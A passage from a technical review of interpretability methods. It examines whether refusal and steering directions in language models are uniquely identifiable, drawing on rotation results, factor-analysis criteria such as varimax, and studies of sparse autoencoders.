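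McCann also concludes that the rotations are uniformly random, with no preferred orientation. The evidence for this is weaker than its p-values of about 1.000 suggest. One test measures the distance between R and the identity matrix, which averages 31.99 against a prediction of 32.00. The square of that distance is 2d − 2tr(R), where tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries, so the test shows only that those entries average close to zero. Another test compares the angles of R's eigenvalues, which a random rotation spreads almost evenly around a circle, but a matrix that just moves every coordinate one place along also spreads them evenly. McCann does exclude simple reorderings, since R was only about 7% closer to the nearest one than to the identity, as expected for a random matrix. But along directions in which the activations barely vary, the data hardly constrain R, so it is close to arbitrary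 there, and both tests give those directions as much weight as any others.

The SAE results raise a more serious puzzle. McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and compared the decoders without any rotation. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the directions in one dictionary had a match in the other with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. These matches are much closer than they should be if a random rotation separates the models. A direction and its randomly rotated copy would have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, and the best match among 4,096 random directions would reach only about 0.16.

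McCann's explanation, that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, can't be the whole answer, because a decoder has to rebuild activations in its own model's coordinates. If the activations rotate, the decoder's directions must rotate with them. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights, with training leaving many decoder directions near their starting points. Those directions would match between models whatever the models had learned. McCann doesn't report how the SAEs were initialised, but this explanation would fit what *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found, which is that SAEs trained on the same model from different starting weights shared only about 30% of their features. Rotating one decoder by R before matching would test this. Features that the models really share should then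 match better, and directions left over from a common starting point should match worse.

The restored reconstruction is limited evidence that individual features match, because a rotation that aligned only the overall covariance could also give a high score. In the bracket-matching model, random noise with the same averages and covariances as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98 on the SAE. A stricter test is whether the same SAE item is active on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation on this test was almost zero before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, which means much of the detail did not carry over.

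McCann recommends rotating steering vectors by R before using them in another model. A test of this would be the most relevant result for refusal, but the experiments applied the vectors without rotating them. The unrotated vectors changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the source model's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, although the measure of change used on Pythia has no sign and can't show whether the effect reversed. In the post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists the improvement from rotating the vectors as a prediction, asks readers to scrutinise the claim of random rotation, and accepts that the account would be wrong if rotation failed to help between two models of 10 billion parameters or more. This is one independent researcher's work on small models, and the basic finding is more secure than the claim about randomness.

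*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives some independent support. Oskin compared two 125-million-parameter transformers trained from different seeds, after aligning the directions they use to produce output tokens. The axes one model used for its concepts were about 90 degrees from the other's, no closer than unrelated axes would be. In another experiment, Oskin chose random axes in advance and trained models to use them in their middle layers, with no loss of quality on later tests.

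If this holds for larger models, a refusal direction found in one model can't be copied into a separately trained model, and a low cosine between the two models' refusal directions would not show that they represent refusal differently. The problem is much smaller for models fine-tuned from the same base, which Sweeney found mostly keep the coordinates they inherit. Between separately trained models, only 0.5 to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable counterpart. It is therefore reasonable to compare refusal directions before and after fine-tuning, but comparing Llama's with Gemma's, for example, requires a fitted map.

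### The null-space argument

The remaining source of non-uniqueness arises within a single model with fixed weights and coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can't identify a steering vector v, because adding a vector that doesn't affect the output scores to v leaves behaviour unchanged. In a supplementary argument, they apply an invertible linear map to one layer's activations and compensate for it in the next layer's weights. They note that this doesn't apply to steering a fixed model, because it requires changing the weights.

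The proof makes three assumptions. First, the model's layers are differentiable almost everywhere, so a small change to the activation has an approximately linear effect on the output scores. Second, the prompts are varied enough that different levels of a trait, such as politeness, produce distinguishable activations. Third, J(x), the matrix of rates at which the scores respond to each coordinate on prompt x, has a rank of at least one, so steering can have some effect. The proof then takes a vector n with Jn = 0 and adds it to v.

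The algebra is correct, but the assumptions don't guarantee that a nonzero vector n with Jn = 0 exists. A rank of at least one allows full rank d, and then only the zero vector satisfies Jn = 0. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, usually far more than its d columns, so its shape allows full rank. The definition of equivalence also covers all prompts, so the same n must satisfy J(x)n = 0 for every x.

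This can fail at the last layer of a transformer. RMSNorm divides the final activation x by its size, so making x slightly longer leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula. The direction of x is therefore a null direction for that prompt, and the only one if the final matrix has full rank. In that case, all three assumptions can hold and every prompt can have a null direction, but no single vector is null for two prompts whose activations point in different directions.

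Earlier layers could have much larger null spaces. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 57 of 4,096 dimensions matter in their Llama model, and 139 of 2,048 in their Qwen model. Even then, the null space shared by all prompts could be trivial. If the output for each prompt depended on a different set of 57 dimensions, 72 prompts could cover the whole space. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the shared null space is what matters and argue that it doesn't shrink when the outputs for all prompts depend on the same dimensions. They assume this overlap and illustrate it with a diagram, but don't measure it.

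Venkatesh and Kurapath got the estimates of 57 and 139 by counting the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts, so these don't come from J either. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't show more than 199 dimensions of variation in any model. Steering along a direction may also have a large effect even if activations rarely vary along it. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and the effect of steering. A better test would calculate J for many prompts, stack the matrices and look for directions with almost no effect in any of them.

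### Evidence from steering experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using 50 pairs of prompts for each trait. They steered the middle layer with each vector v, then with v plus a random vector at right angles to it, and used separate classifiers to score the resulting text for the trait. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

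These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much v changed the scores. The paper's tables give no Cohen's d comparing steering with v to no steering, so small differences could mean either that the two vectors worked equally well or that neither had much effect.

In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared each difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the activations for the same prompts. The pairs had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but Cohen's d stayed below 0.27. They present this as evidence that very different vectors are equivalent. A simpler explanation is that the scores barely responded to either vector. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if steering had a strong effect, some of the components should have pushed the trait the wrong way.

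Other results don't fit the claim of equivalence. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average Cohen's d reached 0.24 to 0.29 for politeness in Llama and for sentiment in both models, above the paper's threshold. In a test across different kinds of prompts, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance alone would make it smaller. The main test also added vectors of length one to v, but the paper doesn't state the length of v. If v was much longer, adding them hardly changed it.

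The most informative test is in the appendix on logits, the model's output scores, because it doesn't rely on classifiers and uses random vectors as long as v. The added random vector changed the logits by 54 to 105% as much as v did, whereas a vector in the null space would have left them unchanged. For formality in Qwen, v moved the logits by 43.73 and the random vector moved them by a further 40.93. For truthfulness in Qwen, the random vector had a larger effect than v, 118.24 against 113.06.

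Venkatesh and Kurapath read the same appendix as support, because adding a random vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector did. The ratio of the first change to the second ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing v both removes one vector and adds another. If the effects of the two vectors are equally large and at right angles, the combined change is √2 times as large as either, which gives a ratio of 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen were 0.71, 0.73, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.67, about what we would expect if the model responded equally to every direction and had no null space. The lower ratios for Llama show that v had a larger effect than a random vector of the same length, as expected of a useful steering vector.

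A weaker claim remains plausible, which is that two vectors could have the same effect on politeness while producing different text. This could happen if, as Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest, a random vector changes the output in scattered ways that don't push a trait consistently in either direction. The two vectors would be equivalent on one measure, and how many vectors are equivalent depends on how coarse the measure is. Whether a model refuses is a coarse measure, so vectors with the same effect on refusal may still differ in other effects. For example, the two refusal vectors gave different TruthfulQA scores.

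Ablation can also distinguish between vectors that have the same effect when used for steering. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two coordinates. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) to an activation then has the same effect on the output. But ablating (1, 0) from the activation (3, 0) leaves (0, 0), while ablating (1, 1) leaves (1.5, −1.5), which removes only half of the first coordinate. In general, if n is at right angles to v and to the activations, adding n to v multiplies the amount that ablation removes along v by |v|²/(|v|² + |n|²). Arditi and colleagues selected refusal directions for their effects under both steering and ablation, so even a large shared null space would leave them less freedom of choice than the argument about steering alone implies.

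## Simple structure as a rule for choosing axes

Thurstone proposed solving the rotation problem with simple structure, which means choosing the rotation in which each test depends on as few factors as possible. This became the usual solution in psychology, and researchers have since applied it to word vectors and image models. The rule always produces axes, but they are the right ones only if the influences behind the data are sparse in the way the rule assumes.

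### Thurstone's rules

Thurstone reasoned that a real causal influence should affect some tests and not others. Spatial ability, for example, might help people with mazes but not with vocabulary. The same influence should also reappear when a psychologist changes the set of tests, since adding vocabulary tests does not change how anyone solves a maze. An axis at an arbitrary angle will usually mix several influences, so most tests will have nonzero loadings on it.

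He turned the first idea into rules about where the zeros in the loading table should fall. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, restates the five rules of 1947 for a table with m factors:

1. Each test has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Each factor has at least m zero loadings.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests have a zero loading on one but not on the other.
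4. With four or more factors, several tests have zero loadings on both factors of every pair.
5. For every pair of factors, few tests load on both.

In the four-test example, the verbal and spatial loadings satisfy every rule that applies to two factors, while the general and contrast loadings contain no zeros. Browne cites Yates's argument that only the first rule defines simple structure and that the others make the solution stable. With m factors, m − 1 suitably placed zeros per factor fix the axes even when the factors may correlate, so any further zeros act as a check. The first rule is also fairly permissive, since with three factors it allows every test to depend on two of them.

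Thurstone applied the rules by eye. He plotted the tests' loadings on two factors at a time and looked for lines of points running out from the centre, which he called radial streaks, so that he could place the axes along them. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes his comment that a plot with points spread evenly inside a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Placing the axes this way could take weeks or months. In *An analytical method for simple structure*, Thurstone (1954) still called the graphical methods the most dependable, although many otherwise competent students could not learn to use them.

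### Varimax and related criteria

Henry Kaiser wanted a method that did not depend on anyone's judgement of a diagram. Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, proposed choosing the rotation that maximises a single number:

V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ² )² ]

Here p is the number of tests and λⱼₖ is the loading of test j on factor k. The bracketed term is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor, and V is the sum of these variances over all factors. Rotation does not change how much of a test's variance the factors explain together, so raising the test's squared loading on one factor lowers the sum of its squared loadings on the others. V is therefore large when each factor has a few large loadings and many near zero.

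In the four-test example, the squared loadings on the verbal factor are 0.64, 0.36, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.0723. The spatial factor has the same variance, so V is about 0.145. On both the general and the contrast factor, the squared loadings are 0.32, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.18, and V is about 0.010. Varimax therefore selects the verbal and spatial axes. V is lowest at the general and contrast axes.

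Several researchers had already proposed the quartimax criterion, which maximises the sum of λⱼₖ⁴ over the whole table. Kaiser objected that it simplifies the description of each test but does nothing to stop every test from loading on the same factor. Suppose that two verbal tests load 0.8 on a general factor and 0.3 on a contrast factor, while two spatial tests load 0.8 and −0.3. After a 45-degree rotation, the verbal tests load 0.78 and 0.35, and the spatial tests load 0.35 and 0.78. The fourth powers add up to 1.67 before the rotation and 1.53 after it, so quartimax keeps the general factor. Before the rotation, all four tests have the same squared loading on each factor, so V is zero. After it, V is 0.115, so varimax splits the general factor in two.

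These two rules are both meant to find simple structure, but they give different answers for the same data. A factor that affects every test equally adds nothing to the quantity varimax maximizes, so a researcher who uses varimax and finds no general factor has learned little about whether one exists.

Crawford and Ferguson combined the two concerns in a family of criteria, which Browne writes as a measure of complexity to minimise:

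f = (1 − κ) Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ λⱼₖ² λⱼₗ² + κ Σₖ Σᵢ≠ⱼ λᵢₖ² λⱼₖ²

The first term is zero when no test loads on more than one factor, and the second grows when many tests load on the same factor. The researcher weights the two terms with κ, a number between 0 and 1. For uncorrelated factors, κ = 0 gives quartimax and κ = 1/p gives varimax. Another criterion, geomin, is closer to Thurstone's first rule. It multiplies each test's squared loadings across all the factors, so one loading near zero is enough for a test to count as simple.

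Target rotation uses knowledge from outside the data. The researcher specifies the loadings that theory predicts, usually zeros, and leaves the rest blank. The rotation then minimises the squared differences between the rotated loadings and the specified ones. It doesn't force them to match, so a badly chosen zero shows up as a large loading. The researcher can then correct the target and rotate again, although Browne notes that after several rounds this becomes exploration guided by human judgement.

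### What the rule assumes

If a general ability and a contrast had actually generated the scores in the four-test example, the correlations would be the same. The value of V at each angle would therefore be unchanged, and varimax would still return the verbal and spatial axes. Those axes would be wrong, but no one could detect the error from the correlations. The data determine which axes are sparsest, but the researcher has to assume that the sparsest axes are the true ones.

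The best defence of that belief is that the alternative requires a coincidence. If the general and contrast factors generated the scores, each test's loading on the contrast factor would have to be exactly as large as its loading on the general factor, and nothing in that theory explains why. The pattern follows directly if each test draws on only one of two abilities. Four such matches might be luck, but forty would be hard to dismiss as luck. The argument is weaker if the psychologist chose tests that each seemed to need only one ability. Browne mentions Yates's suspicion that psychologists came to favour such tests partly because the standard rotation programs handle them well.

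Under a strict version of the assumption, the axes are identifiable. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) studies time series, such as air pressure at many places on Earth, and assumes that each measurement depends on at most one unobserved variable. It proves that the data then determine the unobserved variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. This holds even if the variables are normally distributed, because any mixture of them would break the assumption. The method is useful for dividing a map into climate regions, but the paper notes that the assumption may not suit images.

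Thurstone's other idea, that a real factor should survive a change of tests, offers less independent support than it seems to. Kaiser considered this invariance more fundamental than simple structure. He proved that if all the tests fall into two pure clusters, and each test is first rescaled to have the same weight, the varimax axes do not depend on how many tests each cluster contains. But a commentary in Psychometrika points out that this does not extend to three or more clusters. Even with two clusters, the same proof works for axes that minimise V.

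This removes most of the support in the four-test example. The axes that minimise V are the general and contrast axes, and adding more verbal or spatial tests would not move them. Both descriptions are stable, so stability is no reason to prefer one over the other. The preference for sparse axes is also disputed. *Factor Analysis: Healing an Ailing Model* (Ertel, 2013) calls simple structure a mistake from the beginning and proposes a rotation named Varimin, meant to show how influences combine in each variable.

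### When the scores contain information about the axes

The evidence so far has come from the loadings, which describe how factors affect tests. The factor scores, which describe how much of each factor a person has, can also be sparse. In a language model, rotating the residual stream can create or destroy zeros in the loadings but doesn't change each factor's values on the prompts, so it makes more sense to look for sparsity in the scores across prompts. Illegal intent, for example, is absent from most prompts.

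Whether scores reveal the axes depends on their distribution. If two factors are independent and normal with variance one, the density at (f₁, f₂) is proportional to exp(−(f₁² + f₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. A plot of the scores is then a cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Rohe and Zeng build their argument on an 1860 theorem by James Clerk Maxwell, which implies that no other distribution of independent variables has this symmetry. If the factors are independent but not normal, the cloud is not rotationally symmetric, and its shape can show where the axes are.

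Suppose two independent factors are sparse, each equal to zero for 90% of people and to 3.16 or −3.16, with equal probability, for the rest. If we plot one factor against the other, most people are at the centre, and most of the others lie on one of the two axes. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised score, is 3 for a normal distribution and 10 for each of these factors. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each new factor is a mixture of the old ones, and its kurtosis falls to 6.5. Mixing independent variables brings them closer to normal, so we can search for the original axes by looking for the least normal directions.

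This is the idea behind independent component analysis, which engineers developed for problems such as separating the voices in a recording. Pierre Comon gave it a general formulation in 1994. The method can recover independent sources, up to order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is normally distributed.

Rohe and Zeng show that varimax does much the same thing when applied to principal component scores. The principal components give the right subspace, and varimax then sets the axes within it. Their theorem assumes that the people, documents or prompts are independent draws from one distribution, and that the factors are independent of one another, have equal variance, and each have a kurtosis above 3. Under these conditions, the rotation that maximises the expected value of V recovers the original factors, apart from their order and signs.

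Another theorem extends this to noisy data. As the numbers of rows and columns grow together, the estimated scores converge to the true ones for every row, provided the data do not become too sparse too quickly. Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. So when Thurstone looked for zeros and radial streaks, he was also checking one of the conditions, the one on kurtosis, although he did not think of it in those terms.

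They describe the result as reversing nearly a century of statistical thinking. That is a fair reply to the view that rotation is always a matter of taste, but the older objection still holds for normal factors and for any method that uses only correlations. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, also consider cases where the number of factors grows with the data, as it often does, or where the factors become closer to normal. They show that varimax works in some of these cases and fails in others.

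The independence condition is hard to satisfy. The standard topic model violates it because each document has a fixed total to divide among its topics, so more of one topic means less of another. Rohe and Zeng can fix this by letting document lengths vary more. Independence is also doubtful for harmfulness and refusal. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so factors with those names would be strongly correlated.

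When researchers apply varimax to a contrast between two sets of prompts, the relative sizes of the sets affect whether the kurtosis condition holds. A yes-or-no property that holds for a share q of prompts has a kurtosis of 1/(q(1 − q)) − 3, which is above 3 only if q is below about 21% or above about 79%. For example, the kurtosis is 8.1 if 10% of prompts are harmful and 1 if half are.

Suppose a prompt set has equal numbers of harmful questions, harmful commands, harmless questions and harmless commands, and a model represents harmfulness and grammatical form as two independent factors with values of 1 and −1. The four groups then sit at the corners of a square. The true axes run parallel to its sides, but a 45-degree rotation puts every group on an axis, so each factor is zero for half of the prompts. Averaged over prompts, the fourth powers add up to 2 for the true axes and 4 for the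 rotated ones, so varimax selects the rotated ones. One rotated factor would separate harmful questions from harmless commands, and the other would separate harmful commands from harmless questions.

A researcher could avoid this by using a version of independent component analysis that also accepts low kurtosis, as Rohe and Zeng suggest for a similar case, or by sampling prompts in which harm is rare. Either way, the axes varimax finds depend on both the model and how common each property is in the prompts.

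### Thurstone's boxes and other failures

The best-known failure of automatic rotation occurs on data that Thurstone invented. He took the height, length and width of 30 imaginary boxes and calculated 26 measurements from them, such as height times length, or width divided by height. The true factors are the three dimensions, but only three of the measurements depend on a single dimension, and 21 depend on two. Varimax fails to recover the dimensions, although Thurstone found them by rotating the axes by hand.

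Browne reran the problem with several criteria, starting each from 100 random rotations because a search can stop at a local optimum, a solution that is better than those near it but not necessarily the best overall. The table shows the results when every test had its original weight.

| Criterion | Solutions found | Runs reaching the true dimensions | Was the best-scoring solution the true one? |
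|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax, uncorrelated factors | 1 | 0% | No |
| Quartimax, uncorrelated factors | 1 | 0% | No |
| Geomin, uncorrelated factors | 4 | 27% | No |
| Minimum entropy, uncorrelated factors | 2 | 56% | No |
| Geomin, correlated factors | 4 | 16% | Yes |

Varimax returned the same wrong solution every time, so agreement between runs was no evidence that it was right. Minimum entropy, which favours factors with a few large loadings, reached the true dimensions in more than half of the runs, but a wrong solution scored better. A researcher who did not know how Thurstone made the data would have had no reason to choose the right one.

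Varimax fails here because its criterion is stricter than Thurstone's rules. It rotates toward a table in which each test loads on only one factor, but most of the box measurements properly load on two. Harmful prompts could pose the same difficulty. A request for help with an armed robbery involves both violence and crime, and a set made up mostly of such requests would have few pure cases for locating the separate axes.

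A weighting scheme by Cureton and Mulaik, which gives more influence to tests that seem to depend on one factor, solved the box problem with every criterion Browne tried. He then constructed 12 tests on which it fails, ten that depend on a single factor and two weak ones that depend on two. The scheme gave the ten pure tests a weight of zero, and tests that should have loaded 0.9 on one factor loaded 0.52 on all three. Varimax without the weights worked on these data. Browne concluded that when many variables are complex, a person has to use judgement to choose the solution and then check it on new data.

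Factors from real tests can also fail Thurstone's requirement that they reappear. Browne analysed 16 ability tests taken by 763 people and found that geomin and a criterion from the varimax family gave similar results. The two criteria disagreed in a second analysis, which added 17 other tests and had at most 294 people contributing to any correlation. In the first analysis, a test of memory for names had a loading of at least 0.96 on the long-term retrieval factor under both criteria. In the second, its loading was 0.24 under one and 0.07 under the other. The smaller sample may explain part of this change, but psychologists who saw only one analysis would have described the factor very differently depending on which one they saw.

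Varimax may not make the best use of the correlations. Tuazon and colleagues use a rotation that favours similar loadings for similar items. In their simulations, it recovered the true structure better than the classical methods when tests loaded on several factors, even when they measured similarity by the correlations alone, with no information about wording. They also warn that a sparse factor can be meaningless if the few variables that load on it have nothing in common.

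### Rotated word vectors

Researchers applied these methods early on to word vectors, which are learned representations of each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) trained two kinds of 300-dimensional vectors on English Wikipedia. They rotated the vectors with criteria from the Crawford–Ferguson family, treating words as factor analysis treats tests. Orthogonal rotations preserve cosines, so they left the scores on word-analogy questions unchanged.

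Park and colleagues adapted the word intrusion test to measure whether each dimension had a clear meaning. They took the five words with the highest values on a dimension and added an intruder with a low value on that dimension but a high value on another. In the original test, people try to spot the intruder, but Park and colleagues instead divided the average distance between the intruder and the five words by the average distance among the five. For one kind of vector, this ratio rose from 1.26 to 1.48 with varimax and to 1.60 with a related criterion. In a random sample of dimensions, one original dimension had "householder", "asked" and "indicted" among its top words, while a rotated one had "twitter", "facebook" and "youtube".

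The examples are convincing, but the ratio is weaker evidence than human judgements would be. The researchers calculated its distances from the same vectors they rotated, so it mainly shows that the new axes point towards clusters of words.

Whether rotation improves interpretability overall can depend on the measure. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) scores a dimension by the extent to which similar words have similar values on it, and proves that the total over all dimensions is the same for every orthogonal rotation. On this measure, a rotation can make some dimensions clearer only by making others less clear. Zobnin therefore used principal components, which concentrate the meaning in the first few dimensions. When he trained the same model twice on Russian Wikipedia, the first components of the two runs shared many top words, but the later components,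 whose variances were nearly equal, did not match reliably.

### Testing for preferred axes before rotating

Varimax returns axes even for a round cloud, so it would help to know first whether some axes fit the data better than others. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this and applied it to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared vector space. They computed the principal components of the image vectors, rescaled them to equal variance and dropped the first, which mostly captured the average. They then calculated the average departure of the components' kurtosis from 3 and the largest value of V that any rotation could give.

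To find out what these statistics would be without preferred axes, they rotated each image's vector at random, independently of the others, and recalculated the statistics, repeating this many times. The rotation destroys any shared direction but keeps the length of every vector. Keeping the lengths matters because a cloud of vectors with no preferred axes can still have heavy tails along every axis if some vectors are longer than others.

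For photographs from ImageNet, both statistics were far outside the range of the rotated copies. For images of pure noise passed through the same network, they were well inside it, with p-values of 0.62 and 0.81. The preferred directions therefore come from how CLIP responds to real pictures.

Zhao and colleagues then rotated 50 components with varimax. In the two examples they show, one of which they picked at random, the rotated components grouped similar images, such as butterflies feeding on flowers, while the unrotated ones mixed subjects. For photographs of birds, they also removed components related to the background. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. When they kept all 50 components, it was 39.0%.

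That gain is good evidence that the rotation separated backgrounds from birds. It is weaker evidence about the individual axes, because removing several directions removes the whole subspace they span, and removing any other axes that span it would have given the same accuracy.

Researchers could run the same test on residual-stream activations before naming any axes. A positive result would show that some directions stand out in the activations, but not that varimax finds the ones the model uses. For example, varimax would return the two mixtures for the square formed by harmful and harmless questions and commands, even though the square would pass the test. Its fourth powers add up to 4 on the varimax axes, against about 3 after random rotations.

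## Whether sparse autoencoders settle the choice of axes

Varimax can return no more axes than the activation space has dimensions, but a language model may represent many more concepts than that. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can describe activations with more factors than dimensions, and they rely on sparsity to choose among the possible descriptions. Under certain conditions only one sparse description is possible, but when SAEs are trained on real models, only some of the factors they learn recur from one run to the next.

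### Sparsity in place of a rotation rule

An SAE approximates each activation x as

x ≈ Dz + b

Each column of D is a direction of length one, z lists how strongly each direction is active, and b is a constant vector. D and z correspond to the loadings Λ and the factor scores f in the factor model. A column of D together with its entry in z is called a feature. In a typical SAE for GPT-2, x has 768 coordinates and z has 16,384 entries, of which about 64 are nonzero for any one token.

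The encoder computes z by multiplying x by a single matrix and then applying a rule that sets most entries to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error. Some SAEs add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the entries of z. TopK SAEs instead keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero.

As in the factor model, any invertible matrix T can turn D into DT and z into T⁻¹z without changing the fit. But T⁻¹z will usually have many more nonzero entries than z, so the sparsity requirement rules out almost every T except those that reorder or rescale the features. The requirement must also narrow the choice of z when D is fixed, a problem that does not arise with varimax. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the vectors n for which Dn = 0 form a space of at least 15,616 dimensions, and adding any of them to z leaves the reconstruction unchanged. As with factor score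 indeterminacy, the same activation therefore has many possible scores even when D is known.

### When a sparse description is unique

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the true features are the horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on three lines, and the features are visible in a plot. If two are active at a time, with positive or negative strengths, the activations fill the plane, and any two directions that are not parallel would reconstruct them equally well.

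The general requirement is that no two codes with k active features produce the same activation. This holds if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. With k = 1, the condition holds because any two of the three directions are independent. With k = 2, it fails because four directions in a plane can't be independent. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that under a condition of this kind, enough samples determine the dictionary D and the codes z up to the order and scale of the features. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data.

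The samples also have to be varied. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) point out in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that no method can separate two features that always occur together. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features, that the feature directions are sufficiently distinct, and that every combination of K features occurs with varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other exact dictionary that meets the same standard of distinctness can use fewer active features per input. Such a dictionary can have fewer features overall only if it uses at least twice as many at a time.

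These conditions are hard for a language model to meet. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result that allows for an unknown number of features, but requires their directions to be almost at right angles. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) think language models probably can't avoid having features with similar directions. The variety condition is especially hard to meet for harmfulness and refusal because they usually occur together.

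Even if a unique dictionary exists, an SAE may not find it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the SAE objective fully recovers the true features only in the limit where almost every input has a single active feature. SAEs for language models commonly use between 32 and 150 active features per input.

### Concepts that occupy a plane or a curved surface

The theory assumes that each concept is one direction with a variable strength, but some concepts have a different shape. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the days of the week in a circle and colours on a curved surface. The shapes matter for behaviour. When they moved an activation gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

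A circle lies in a plane, so an SAE can represent it with two directions that span the plane. Any other pair that spans the plane would work equally well, so the rotation problem remains. Sparsity helps little, since most points on a circle need two coordinates whichever axes one picks. The SAE can instead cover the circle with many features, each active on a short stretch of it, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. Tiling needs fewer active features at a time, but nothing determines the number of tiles or where one ends and the next begins.

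An ideal sparse decoder provably uses the same k features for every point of a shape in a k-dimensional subspace if the dictionary contains k directions that span the subspace and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a plane, the cosine between any two directions must be below 1/3. Seven features spaced evenly around a circle break this condition, because neighbours have a cosine of 0.62. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't determine which of the many suitable pairs of directions training will find.

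Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. All five needed many more features to rebuild a shape than the shape had dimensions, and the features covered overlapping regions. Among the features for calendar years, some tracked the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. If kinds of harm shade into one another as colours do, an SAE could divide them up in several equally good ways, and a feature named "violence" would belong to just one of those divisions.

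### Training the same SAE twice

A direct test of uniqueness is to retrain an SAE from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose did this with the same data in the same order. They paired each feature in one SAE with one in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a pair as shared only if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave the same pair, and both cosines were at least 0.7.

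Their figure of 30% comes from an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% for an SAE with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The closest feature in the SAE it was compared with had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something unrelated.

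Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the SAE objective, and conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model uses. But local optima are a different problem from rotation. Rotated factors fit exactly as well as the originals, whereas one local optimum can be better than another. There could therefore be a unique best dictionary that training misses. The experiment shows that a single training run is not enough to find such a dictionary, but doesn't rule one out.

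### Changing the size of the dictionary

The researcher chooses the number of features, much as they choose the set of tests in factor analysis. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this choice with eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

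"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it gets worse, the feature duplicates something already there. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve it. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 of these relative to the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, and its features were not just coarser versions of those in the larger one.

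Larger dictionaries can also fail by merging features that the network computes separately. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape has six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours the nine-feature dictionary. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues rules this out if the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, because a single direction cannot reproduce a changing mixture. If each is either present or absent, the nine-feature dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly and the theorem does not apply.

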